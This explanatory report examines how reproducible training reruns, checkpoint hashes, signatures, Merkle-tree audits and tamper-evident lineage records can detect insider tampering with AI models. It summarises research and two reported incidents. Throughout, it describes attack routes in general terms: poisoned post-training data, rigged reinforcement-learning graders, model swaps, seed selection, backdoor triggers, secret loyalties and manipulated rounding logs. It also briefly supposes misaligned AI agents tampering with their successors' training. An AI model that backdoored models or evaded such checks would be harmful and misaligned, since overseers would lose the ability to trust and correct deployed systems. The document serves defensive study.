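# Reproducible training and checkpoint integrity as checks against insider tampering with AI models

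## What an insider could change, and what a check would have to prove

A trained AI model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a program that runs them. Developers save copies of that file during training. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and it often includes the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A checkpoint has integrity if it came from the training run that the developer approved and nobody has secretly altered it. Training is reproducible if someone else can repeat it from recorded inputs and get the same weights. One proposed defence against insiders uses reproducible training to check a checkpoint's integrity. If a company can repeat a run and get an identical file, it is hard to see how anyone could have added something unrecorded to the original.

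An insider here is a person or AI agent with legitimate access to the systems that train or serve the model. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on hidden tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list recruits of foreign intelligence services, ideologues and employees with a grievance. They also worry about executives, junior engineers with hands-on access to training, and misaligned AI agents that tamper with the training of their successors. They rate an insider attack as moderately likely, but less likely than an attack by a nation-state, though the categories overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee.

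Insider access matters most in post-training, the shorter phases that turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. An outsider can try to poison the earlier phase by publishing web pages and hoping the developer collects them. Post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker generally needs to be an insider, though outsiders can influence some of it, such as the thumbs-up ratings users give. An insider can also read the company's data filters and write poisoned data that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web data, which is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

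### From base checkpoint to served model

Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. It produces a file called the base checkpoint. Every later step builds on this file, so an insider who alters it contaminates them all.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Staff write or collect prompts with good example answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like them. An insider could add poisoned examples to this dataset, or change the data-loading code so that it also reads a second, unlisted folder. In the second case, a reviewer who inspects the dataset would find nothing wrong.

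In preference training, human raters or another AI model compare pairs of answers, and the algorithm shifts the model towards the preferred ones. The labels are the natural target for an insider, who could flip the preferences on one topic without changing any text.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require example answers. The model attempts tasks, a grader (a test suite, a program or another model) scores each attempt, or "rollout", and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the model generates much of the training data during the run, an insider doesn't need to alter a dataset to tamper with the model. Adding a small hidden bonus to the grader for recommending one supplier's software might be enough to make the model favour that software.

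Finally, engineers convert the approved checkpoint for serving. They often round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, split the file across machines and load it with a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. An insider with access to these machines could replace the approved weights with a different set, which is called a model swap. Banerjee, in an essay that preceded the report with Aarne, notes that a swap avoids every data-level defence because the attacker trains the poisoned version separately. Conversion also makes tampering harder to detect, since the served file legitimately differs from the approved one. The conversion must therefore be recorded and repeatable.

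At any stage, an insider could change the random seeds to alter the random choices in a run, or change the logs to hide what happened. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026), a paper on open-source licensing, gives a fuller list of what determines a model. The list includes the training code, dataset, settings, random numbers actually drawn, software libraries, compilers, type of processor and wiring between machines. A lineage record, the account of what went into a checkpoint, would have to cover everything on that list.

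Some alterations are easy to spot. Setting weights to zero leaves visible zeros, and adding random noise to them makes the model's error rise sharply above the values that developers log with each checkpoint. Banerjee adds that developers who have the information to detect an attack may not look at it, and he would not be surprised if those in a hurry skip the comparison.

### Why testing the finished model may miss the tampering

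Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up on benchmarks. The subversion that worries them most is a secret loyalty, a deliberately trained and undisclosed disposition to advance the interests of a particular actor, such as a government, a company or a single executive.

A narrow version depends on a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Testers who do not know the trigger have to find it by chance. A string of ten random lower-case letters has 26¹⁰ possibilities, about 141 trillion, and the trigger need not be a string. An attacker could also require two conditions at once, one of which never occurs in the developer's own test environment. Banerjee thinks that pre-deployment testing would quite plausibly expose a backdoor that activates across,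 say, all American codebases, whereas one that activates on an obscure phrase is harder to detect but affects only the places where the phrase appears.

A model with a broader loyalty would need no trigger. It would judge for itself when to help its hidden principal and would behave well whenever it suspected a test. Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models still lacked the situational awareness and agency for this, but might acquire both soon. The threat also depends on two assumptions, which Banerjee holds with some uncertainty: that training can reliably instil a chosen disposition, and that proving its presence afterwards is difficult. If both hold, a clean test report is weak evidence. The history of the weights provides a different kind of evidence, because a reviewer can notice that an unapproved file entered the training run without having to guess the trigger.

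### Three claims that are easy to run together

"This model has not been tampered with" bundles three statements, and each needs its own evidence.

The **identity claim** is that the weights in service are the approved weights. A single mismatch between the two files that isn't due to conversion disproves it.

The **derivation claim** is that the approved weights came only from the recorded data, code and parent checkpoint. A company can show fairly easily that it used the approved data, but showing that it used nothing else is harder. A rerun executes all or part of the training a second time from its recorded inputs. An exact rerun is attractive because it should produce different weights if the original run had another input that affected them. To refute the claim, an investigator would have to find such an unrecorded input, or repeat a deterministic run correctly and get different weights.

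The **harmlessness claim** is that the recorded data, code and parent checkpoint contained nothing malicious. A single poisoned example, rigged grader or compromised parent checkpoint would make it false. A perfect rerun can't support this claim, because it would also reproduce the effects of anything malicious in the approved inputs. Researchers have also shown that poisoned data can escape inspection.

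The same act can fall under different claims, depending on when it happens and whether the record includes it.

| What the insider does | Claim that becomes false |
|---|---|
| Adds training data or changes code without recording it | Derivation |
| Gets poisoned data or a rigged grader through approval | Harmlessness |
| Runs with a seed other than the recorded one | Derivation |
| Swaps the weights before approval | Derivation |
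| Swaps the weights after approval | Identity |
| Edits the logs | None directly; the evidence for all three weakens |

If an insider swaps the model file before approval, the company approves the substituted file, records its fingerprint and serves exactly that file. Every later comparison succeeds because the served file is the approved one. Only someone who checks where the approved file came from has a chance of noticing the swap.

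### Hashes, signatures, seeds and the order of addition

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a terabyte of weights. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint. This makes the identity claim easy to check, and Banerjee recommends regularly comparing the hash of deployed weights with a reference hash. A hash can't show how much two checkpoints differ, because two that differ only in the last digit of one weight have hashes as different as those of two unrelated models.

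To create a digital signature, the signer applies a private key to a file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key endorsed exactly that file. Banerjee and Aarne consider signed checkpoints, with provenance checked at each stage of development, the most promising defence against model swaps. But a signature is evidence only of endorsement, and an insider who controls the private key can sign a poisoned checkpoint.

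Training software usually generates its "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen value, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. The sequence determines the order of the training examples, which parts of the network the code temporarily switches off during training, and which word the model outputs when several are likely. With a recorded seed, a second party checking the derivation claim can in principle repeat all of these choices.

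Even so, two honest runs with the same seed can end in different weights. A computation is bitwise reproducible if the same inputs give exactly the same bits every time, and ordinary addition on a parallel machine may not be. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result. On a machine that keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101, because 100.8 rounds up. Real processors keep more digits, but rounding has the same kind of effect. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small units, and the order in which it adds the partial sums can vary from run to run. Hatta lists this order among the hardware causes of divergence, along with the software library's choice between alternative algorithms for the same operation.

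Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit between two runs can spread to later steps. In reinforcement learning, it can change a single word the model generates, after which the two runs train on different rollouts. A reviewer who then compares hashes sees a mismatch and cannot tell whether rounding or tampering caused it. Accepting weights that are merely close would avoid the false alarm, but it would also let an insider make changes small enough to fall within the tolerance.

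The idea of settling such questions by repetition comes from ordinary software. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the binary file that users run. A compromised build server can insert malicious instructions into the binary while the published source stays clean. Free-software projects such as Debian, Tails and NixOS have worked for over a decade on reproducible builds, which let independent parties compile the same source with the same tools and compare the results bit for bit. To go undetected, an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way. Hatta proposes treating a training pipeline like a compiler, with data, code and settings as the source and weights as the binary. The analogy is weaker for the source, because a programmer can often see what code does by reading it, but reading a training example does not reveal what a model will learn from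 it.

### Two reported cases

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for "maliciously interfering" with a model training project. The company said that its large language models were unaffected and that online reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were overblown, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses*. It then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan (about US$1.1 million), as Wang and Jin report in *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*. A court found a breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*.

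What he did is disputed, and 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, gives both accounts. He said on a podcast in October 2026 that he had used a program to stall or stop another intern's jobs about five times in ten days, but he rejects the word "poisoning". Five former colleagues, writing under their own names, allege a campaign against two research projects from March to July 2024. They say he added noise to the weights of a text encoder that the training loaded, changed the optimizer so that the model moved towards larger errors, and doubled the size of each training step while the logs showed normal values. They also say he replaced the fixed seed for shuffling the data with the current time, so that colleagues could not replay a failure to find its cause.

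In his version, none of the three claims is at stake, because stopping a job wastes time and computing power without changing what the weights derive from. In his colleagues' version, the derivation claim fails because the team was not using the code and encoder it believed it was using. Comparing hashes of those files with hashes of trusted copies would have exposed the substitutions, but the training logs were allegedly part of the deception. For checks that rely on reruns, the most important detail is the alleged change of seed, which would have prevented the team from repeating the run. The alleged aim was to make models fail, and neither version involves a secret loyalty.

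In the second case, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on 14 May 2025. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, xAI blamed an unauthorized change that someone had made to the prompt of the Grok bot on the social network X at about 3:15 that morning. xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February (The Decoder, 2025).

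If xAI's account is right, the change left the weights, and therefore their hash, untouched. The identity and derivation claims, which concern weights, could both have been true while the product misbehaved in public, and rerunning the training would not have revealed the change. A check that covered this case would have to treat the system prompt as part of what the company approves, and compare the prompt the servers load with the approved text. xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but its statement conceded that the change had circumvented it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company has since published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but outsiders still have to take xAI's word that the servers run the same text.

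## The case for rerunning the training and comparing the result

A training run is, in effect, a function that takes a parent checkpoint, data, code, settings and random numbers, and returns new weights. If the run is bitwise reproducible, anyone who has the recorded inputs can test the record by rerunning the training and checking whether the weights match.

Suppose an insider adds forty poisoned examples to a fine-tuning run and leaves them out of the record. A colleague who reruns the training as recorded gets a file whose hash differs from the original's. She can find this mismatch without trusting the word or the logs of the people who ran the training.

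If the rerun matches, the recorded inputs are enough to produce the approved weights bit for bit. The original run may still have read an unlisted file, but that file didn't change the weights or what they do. An insider who wants a poisoned model to pass this check must therefore put the poison in the listed data, code or parent checkpoint, where a reviewer has at least a chance of finding it.

The case for rerunning the training depends on an exact comparison. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an attacker can plant a backdoor with just a few data points, so a check that gives only probable assurance about a run could miss it.

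### What a run needs before anyone can repeat it

Banerjee and Aarne point out that a reference hash works for a served model, but a model in training changes at every step, so there is no fixed reference to compare it with. They therefore consider deterministic, replicable runs, open to independent audit, a promising direction, and warn that auditors who can't reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. They call for research on this but don't propose a design.

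The first four of Hatta's seven requirements for reproducible AI builds come close to specifying how to rerun the training, although they are meant to let strangers check a published open-source model.

The first is a complete, machine-readable list of inputs. The list has to identify the exact training data, because a similar dataset gives different weights. It also covers the code, settings, software and hardware that determine a model, and the starting weights or the seed that generates them. Hatta adds the optimizer's state at each checkpoint. Many optimizers keep running averages of past adjustments, and an insider who altered those averages in a saved checkpoint would change later updates without touching the saved weights.

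Second, these inputs must give bit-identical outputs, either directly or after a conversion known to be equivalent. Developers can fix the seeds, turn on their software libraries' deterministic modes, and use arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on how many items the processor handles at once. Where training is too large to be fully deterministic, Hatta would let the developer declare a "reproducibility budget" consisting of a permitted numerical difference and a statistical test for it. That is reasonable for scientists who want to confirm a result, but like any other tolerance, it leaves an insider room to make small changes.

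Third, the developer must either disclose the exact hardware and low-level software configuration that the result depends on, or supply modified libraries that give the same result on other machines.

In the fourth, which Hatta calls third-party attestation, independent organisations retrain the model, or at least rerun it, and publish the hashes they get. Volunteers already do this for Debian's software packages, and Hatta suggests that Hugging Face, MLCommons or a new consortium could do it for AI models. A company that keeps its post-training data secret is unlikely to hand it to a public body, so the nearest equivalent is probably a separate team inside the company. Hatta concedes that few organisations could afford to reproduce a trillion-parameter model in full at 2026 prices.

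### Finding the first point of disagreement

When a rerun gives a different hash, both parties know that the runs differed but not where, and either could blame the other. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, address this with a procedure adapted from the "verification game" that Teutsch and Reitwießner designed for blockchains. With the inputs fixed in advance, a trainer runs the training, an auditor repeats it for a client, and a judge with little computing power settles any dispute.

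1. Before training, the trainer commits to the inputs by depositing hashes of the data, code, settings, seed and parent checkpoint.
2. During training, the trainer hashes the weights at regular intervals, and afterwards combines the hashes into a Merkle tree.
3. The auditor repeats the run from the same inputs and builds a second tree.
4. The two compare the roots of their trees. If the roots agree, the audit is over.
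5. If the roots differ, they work down the trees to the first checkpoint on which they disagree.
6. The judge starts from the last checkpoint on which they agree, repeats the training up to the next one, and sees whose hash is right.

To build a Merkle tree, the trainer joins the checkpoint hashes in neighbouring pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process on the resulting hashes until only one, the root, remains. Changing any checkpoint changes its hash, the hash of its pair, and so on up to the root. The 32-byte root therefore commits the trainer to every checkpoint in the run.

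Suppose a run has 1,024 checkpoints, and an unlisted batch of data entered the training between checkpoints 699 and 700, so the parties' root hashes differ. They first compare the hash that covers checkpoints 1 to 512. It matches, so the first disagreement must lie in 513 to 1,024. They then compare the hash for 513 to 768, which differs, so the first disagreement is in that range. Eight more comparisons narrow it to checkpoint 700. Ten comparisons are enough because each one halves the range and 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The judge then repeats one of the 1,024 intervals, which takes about 42 minutes on the same machines if the full run took 30 days.

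The tree is more useful as a commitment than as a way to speed up the search. A plain list of 1,024 hashes fills only 32 kilobytes, which a computer could scan instantly, and *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) skips the halving and sends all the hashes in one round when there are fewer than a hundred. As a commitment, the tree prevents a trainer who has handed over the root from rewriting the history of the run after learning which part the auditor doubts. If the trainer refuses to reveal a part of the tree in time, Srivastava and colleagues treat the audit as failed. The auditor, in turn, can't accuse the trainer without showing where the two runs diverged.

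The point where the rerun first differs from the original can help investigators find the cause. If only the last checkpoint differs, somebody may have swapped the file after training ended. A difference at the first checkpoint suggests the wrong parent model, code or settings, while one that first appears in the middle narrows the search to a few data batches. A mismatch doesn't prove malice, since a forgotten software update or a faulty processor could also cause one.

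Arun and colleagues reduce the work further. Saving and hashing a large model at every step takes a lot of storage and computation, so their trainers save only a few checkpoints at first, then repeat just the disputed stretch, saving checkpoints more often. With 20 checkpoints per round, each trainer repeats less than 6 per cent of the run. With 100, the figure falls to about 1 per cent, but storage for a model of 8 billion parameters (individual weights) rises from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes. Once they have isolated a single training step, they compare hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation within it. The judge then has to recompute at most one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, using about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

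### An early demonstration on three kinds of processor

The procedure fails if two honest parties get different weights. Srivastava and colleagues found that training on different types of graphics processor produced different weights, even with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of processor produced the same weights. They wanted to make results match across types as well, so that a client who had hired a company to train a model could choose among more auditors.

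They used three Nvidia processors (the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti) and two small models. They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, from random starting weights on 50,000 small images. They fine-tuned the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model, on Shakespeare.

Rounding errors first appear in the last digits of a result, so in this method the trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers, which carry many more digits than the final model needs, and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the network. Usually this removes the digits on which two processors disagree, but sometimes it makes the disagreement larger. Suppose that both processors calculate to three decimal places and round to one. If the trainer's processor gives 2.449 and the auditor's gives 2.451, the first rounds to 2.4 and the second to 2.5, so a difference of 0.002 becomes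 a difference of 0.1.

To fix this, the trainer logs whether numbers were rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way. If the entry is "down", the auditor rounds 2.451 to 2.4 instead of 2.5. But copying every direction would introduce new errors. If the trainer gets 2.401 and the auditor gets 2.399, both normally round to 2.4, but an auditor who followed the entry "down" would round 2.399 to 2.3. The trainer therefore logs a direction only if the number is further from its rounded value than a threshold, and otherwise logs "ignore". The researchers chose the thresholds by measuring how much the processors' results differed for each kind of operation.

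The same random seed gave the same numbers on five types of processor only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. Beyond that length, one older type gave different numbers. Srivastava and colleagues therefore generated longer lists in pieces short enough to match on all five. A lineage record that gave only the seed for the random number generator would not have been enough to repeat these runs.

With both measures in place, every pairing of the three processor types produced identical weights for both models. Rounding without the log did not.

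| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per step without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time per step for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
| Time per step for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |
| Log per step, one byte per entry | 456 MB | 92 MB |
| Log per step after packing and compression | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Corrections by the auditor per step | about 25 | about 21 |

The trainer's step took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as a step without rounding or writing to disk, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Because of this baseline, the ratios may leave out some of the extra time needed for 64-bit arithmetic, which the researchers list separately as a limitation.

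Storage looks like the bigger problem. Each log entry has three possible values, and the researchers packed five entries into a byte, which cut the log by 77 per cent. Even so, each training step adds 96 MB, and the full ResNet-50 run takes about 78,000 steps (a hundred passes over 50,000 images in batches of 64), so its log would be around 7.5 terabytes. The model's weights take up less than 100 MB. The auditor needed only about 25 of the roughly 450 million entries the trainer wrote per step, but nobody could tell in advance which ones, and Srivastava and colleagues leave that prediction to future work. Coarser rounding removed the need for corrections in both tasks with no loss of accuracy, but it made training slower.

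### Could a trainer hide something in the rounding log?

The log gives the trainer some influence over the auditor's arithmetic. Srivastava and colleagues consider a trainer who knows which processor the auditor will use. Such a trainer could find where the auditor's results will fall near a rounding boundary and choose which way each one rounds. With *n* such results there are 2ⁿ possible models, and the trainer could pick the one that best suits a hidden purpose.

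They argue that an attacker can do little with this. The trainer must still use the approved data and settings and can only choose among the models those inputs allow, so it cannot plant an arbitrary backdoor. They also found that differences between processors moved the weights by a distance of 1.1 on average, compared with 133.2 for a change in the order of the training data. They reason that a client who would accept the model under any random data order should also accept it under any honest-looking pattern of rounding.

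The comparison of distances is more persuasive than the researchers' other point, that the number of corrections is small. Fine-tuning GPT-2 took about 2,100 steps, and 21 corrections per step add up to about 45,000 choices between up and down. A clever attacker might be able to exploit those choices without trying every combination, which would be impossible. The published procedure also has a gap, because it assumes that the auditor copies a choice only near a boundary, but the pseudocode applies the logged direction without checking how near the auditor's own result is. Adding that check would be simple, and an auditor could also be suspicious of a run that needed far more corrections than usual. The researchers say that the effects of a manipulated log need more study.

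The figure of 133.2 may be the more useful one to an insider. Someone who can choose the seed controls the order of the data, and could train several models with different seeds, keep the one that suits them best and truthfully record its seed. A rerun would match perfectly, so someone outside the training team should choose the seed after the other inputs are final.

Srivastava and colleagues also state that their method requires the parties to trust the auditor, the trainer to be willing to show the auditor the weights, and at least one auditor to be honest. They left distributed training, in which many processors share one run, to later work. Both of their models were tiny even by the standards of 2024, and neither experiment involved reinforcement learning.

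### Larger and distributed runs

Arun and colleagues object that nothing guarantees that errors will stay within the extra digits. They also note that developers now train in 16-bit formats to save memory, whereas this method needs higher precision. They propose RepOps, a software library that performs additions in a fixed order on every processor, so honest parties get the same result without a log. They tested it on training a Llama language model with about a billion parameters and on fine-tuning one with 8 billion, but each run used a single processor and 32-bit numbers. Training the smaller model took 67 per cent longer on an A100, a data-centre processor, and the slowdown was greater on a cheaper one.

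OPEN-1B extends this approach to a distributed run. Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn like most of the Verde team, trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 48 H100 processors. The run took 80,957 steps and about a month. Their software fixes the order of additions within and between processors. It also defines the training data as one sequence that stays the same however many machines share the work.

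As a result, a single computer can check any step. It does the work of each of the 48 processors in turn, adds their results in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and compares hashes. The software computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, which avoids the problem Srivastava and colleagues had with long lists. The developers published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a full checkpoint for every hundredth step.

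Training took 27.8 days of active computing on 48 processors, which would take more than three and a half years on one. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many volunteers to check separate steps. If each step starts from the hash at which the previous one ended, the checks together cover the whole run. They restarted training several times after engineering problems and compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the earlier attempt.

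That is a big advance on GPT-2 and Shakespeare, but it is the company's account of its own system, covers only pre-training, and reports no completed outside audit. The run was about five times slower than it would have been with ordinary, optimised software. Gensyn describes RepOps as proprietary, which matters for tampering because an original run and a replay that use the same compromised library would match.

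Other work could reduce that dependence. *Hawkeye* (2026), by Badash and colleagues, reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia's graphics processors exactly on an ordinary processor, according to *ReplayAudit* (2026). A judge could then recheck those operations on a different kind of hardware. *ReplayAudit* applies deterministic replay to fine-tuning, checking selected intervals of a run.

### Turning the auditor into a second team

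Srivastava et al. and Arun et al. both begin with a client who distrusts an outside company. A developer worried about insiders could assign the same roles to its own staff. The team that runs the post-training would be the trainer, and a second team, with separate credentials and machines that the first team can't access, would be the auditor. The judge could be a security group or an outside firm, since it has to repeat only a small part of the run.

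Rerunning the training is easier within a company in one respect, because the company can give both teams the same type of processor. Srivastava and colleagues needed rounding logs because their auditors had different processors, but their runs on matching processors agreed without any log. It is less clear whether runs on a large cluster would also agree.

Having a second team at the same company rerun the training carries a risk, because colleagues share files. Suppose an insider has changed the data-loading code so that it also reads poisoned data from an unlisted folder. If the second team copies the first team's working directory, it copies the altered loader too. The rerun then reads the same poisoned data, the hashes match, and the company has false evidence that the run was clean. The second team must therefore obtain each input independently.

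| Input | Shortcut that would defeat the rerun | Independent route |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Read the first team's folder | Fetch the approved copy from an archive and check its hash |
| Code | Copy the first team's working directory | Take the approved version from the code repository |
| Libraries and compilers | Load the first team's ready-made software package | Build the package from the approved list on separate machines |
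| Parent checkpoint | Copy it from the first team's storage | Use the copy archived at its approval and check its hash |
| Seed | Accept the seed the first team reports | Have someone outside the first team draw it once the other inputs are final |

The approved hashes also have to come from somewhere the first team can't edit. Otherwise an insider could replace the dataset and its reference hash together, and the second team would verify the wrong file.

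For reinforcement learning, the second team also has to regenerate the rollouts from the recorded seeds and score them with its own copy of the grader. If it saved time by training on the first team's stored rollouts, the rerun would show only that those rollouts lead to those weights. It would not show that the model produced them or that the approved grader scored them, so an insider who had edited the stored rollouts or scores would go undetected.

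If the second team does all this and still gets a different result, the company has a warning of possible tampering. If the judge finds that the second team was right, the company can instead deploy that team's finished weights, which were made from the approved inputs.

The guarantee requires at least one honest party. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that if every party is dishonest, their referee accepts a wrong result. They also warn that trainers might collude or suffer related faults, for instance because they use the same data centre. Such links are common inside a company. Two teams that look separate on the organisation chart offer much less protection if they share a system administrator. The same applies if both teams let the same AI agent set up their runs, since a misaligned agent would then be a single insider with access to both.

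## The case for tamper-evident records of data, code and checkpoints

Comparing two hashes would reveal in minutes that an insider had copied a different file onto the servers, while a second training run would take much longer. An insider can also add a folder of poisoned examples to a run when nobody keeps a list of what goes in. These are probably the easiest ways to tamper with a model, since the attacker doesn't have to get anything past a reviewer. A company could make both much harder without repeating any training. It would keep a tamper-evident record of what went into every checkpoint, meaning one that nobody can alter without leaving a trace. It would also restrict who can change data and deploy models, and refuse to serve any file that lacks a complete record.

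### Davidson's three plans

Tom Davidson compares three levels of protection in Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that he calls rough.

Under Plan A, a company prevents anyone from replacing a widely deployed model with one that has different weights or a different prompt. It audits the trained model by testing its behaviour and examining its internals. It also tracks all training data in a tamper-proof way. Plan B drops the tracking. Plan C also drops the protection against swaps, leaving only the audits.

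In January 2026 Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C. If he was right, an insider could fine-tune a separate copy of a model to be secretly loyal and deploy it while auditors examined the original. He thinks this could be much easier than a sophisticated data-poisoning attack. Better machine-learning techniques wouldn't help, because the auditors would never see the deployed model.

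Davidson doesn't document his suspicion, and at least one company has since begun to act. In April 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of tying its models' outputs to a specific set of weights, which is one part of Plan B. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of its security targets, explains that very sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training. The company says it had a prototype running on its production systems by October. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) also sets a target of 1 January 2027 for something like Plan A, with central records of all its critical AI development that AI systems would search for signs of tampering by human or AI insiders.

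Davidson prefers Plan A because it lets defenders filter poisoned data out before training, or keep all the data and use it to guide the audit afterwards. Under Plan B, they have to find an unknown backdoor in the finished weights. He expects that to fail eventually and would accept Plan B only as a stopgap while a company builds Plan A. He thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, because AI will have sped up the engineering. But if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, he expects them to be at Plan B.

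His preference depends on the record being complete and on defenders being able to recognise poison in the data they inspect.

### What the record has to contain

Developers have to record a training run as it happens. With ordinary software, a developer who has lost the build log can in principle rebuild the program to get a new one. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) argues that this doesn't work for AI models, because training usually isn't deterministic, so the original record is the only authoritative account of where a checkpoint came from. Even a company that can repeat its runs exactly needs a record of what went into them.

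Many developers already use experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, which save the settings, dataset references and results of each run. Those tools collect much of the right information, but anyone with write access to an ordinary database can change an entry later.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) recommends that a company record the data, code, software environment, settings, processors and output files of a training run. The table adds the parent checkpoint, the source of synthetic data, the graders and the approvers, which matter when the suspect is an insider.

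| Field | What the company records | What an insider could otherwise hide |
|---|---|---|
| Parent checkpoint | Hash of the starting weights and optimizer state | A poisoned starting model |
| Datasets | Hash of each dataset, the sampling rule and the order of examples | Added, missing or repeated examples |
| Transformations | Each filter, edit and format change, with hashes before and after | Poison added during cleaning |
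| Generating model | For synthetic data, hash of the model that wrote each example | Examples from a compromised model |
| Code | Identifier of the exact version in the code repository | A data loader that reads an extra folder |
| Container | Hash of the packaged software, with driver versions and processor type | An altered library |
| Settings | Learning rate, batch size and every other chosen value | A change that weakens the model |
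| Seeds | Each seed and who drew it | A choice among several trial runs |
| Graders | Hashes of test suites, grading code, grading prompts and grader weights | A hidden bonus for one behaviour |
| Approvers | Signature of each person who approved an input or checkpoint | An approval that nobody gave |
| Output | Hash of each saved checkpoint | A swapped file |

Banerjee and Aarne consider the identity of the generating model critical because of an effect called subliminal learning. A model with some trait can write innocuous data unrelated to the trait, and a second model trained on that data can still acquire it. This works only if both models descend from the same base model. A reviewer might therefore find nothing wrong with the examples and have reason for suspicion only after learning which model wrote them. Davidson suggests special caution with data generated partway through a run,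 since an attacker with access to the half-trained model could design innocuous-looking examples for it.

The filters that screen out poisoned data need protection too. Banerjee and Aarne describe an "algorithm swap", in which an insider replaces a filter with a less accurate one. They recommend that several people approve every filter update.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* stores random seeds as hashes. An investigator can use a hash to confirm a claimed seed, but rerunning the training requires the seed itself, so the company must also keep the original value somewhere safe.

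Reinforcement learning makes the record harder to keep. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for verifying the training of neural networks, notes that one representative ledger for scientific computing relies on every task being fully specified before it runs. In reinforcement learning, a company can specify the prompts, graders and seeds in advance, but not the rollouts and their scores, which the training system has to log as it produces them.

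A still fuller record would include the weights, gradients (the computed adjustments), optimizer state and data batch at every step. Banerjee and Aarne expect storing all this to create major bottlenecks. A company could instead log a hash for every step and keep the full files for only a few steps, as Gensyn did with OPEN-1B.

### Storage and logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

Banerjee and Aarne recommend keeping training data on write-once storage, which lets a user save a file once and then only read it. They also recommend storing copies in several places, re-hashing the data regularly to detect changes, and requiring more than one person to approve any change to a dataset. The files need this protection as much as their hashes do, because if an insider deletes a poisoned dataset, investigators can't recover its contents from the hash.

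A company can record the hashes in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones unnoticed. The best-known example is the set of public logs that record every certificate browsers use to recognise websites. Engineers created them after hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued these certificates, in 2011. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explains that the logs don't stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, but they let the website's owner find it and hold the issuer to account. Machine-learning researchers have begun to move from editable logs to hashes and append-only records, according to the literature review *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026).

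Most such logs use a Merkle tree, the structure that trainers use to commit to their checkpoints before a rerun. Suppose a company has a million post-training examples. It hashes each one, builds the tree and publishes the signed root inside the company. An auditor later asks whether a particular example was in the dataset, and the company answers with an inclusion proof:

1. The company gives the auditor the example's position and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree.
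2. The auditor hashes the example, joins the result to its neighbour's hash and hashes the pair.
3. The auditor repeats this with the neighbour at the next level, and so on to the top.
4. If the final result equals the signed root, the example was in the dataset.

Each level has half as many hashes as the one below, so a million examples need 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Without a tree, the company would have to send all one million hashes, or 32 megabytes.

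Whether tampering is detected depends on what each hash covers. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a paper on attacks on sound classifiers, each entry's hash covers an example's identifier and label as well as its files, so an insider who flipped one label would change the root hash. The training program checks the root hash before it loads any data and stops if it doesn't match.

Tamper-evident records take little computing time. Meiklejohn and colleagues built a tree with 100 million entries in 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. In their design, an entry's contents determine its place in the tree, so a company can also prove that an example is absent by showing that its place is empty, without revealing the rest of the data. This rules out only exact copies, because moving one comma in a poisoned example would change its place in the tree.

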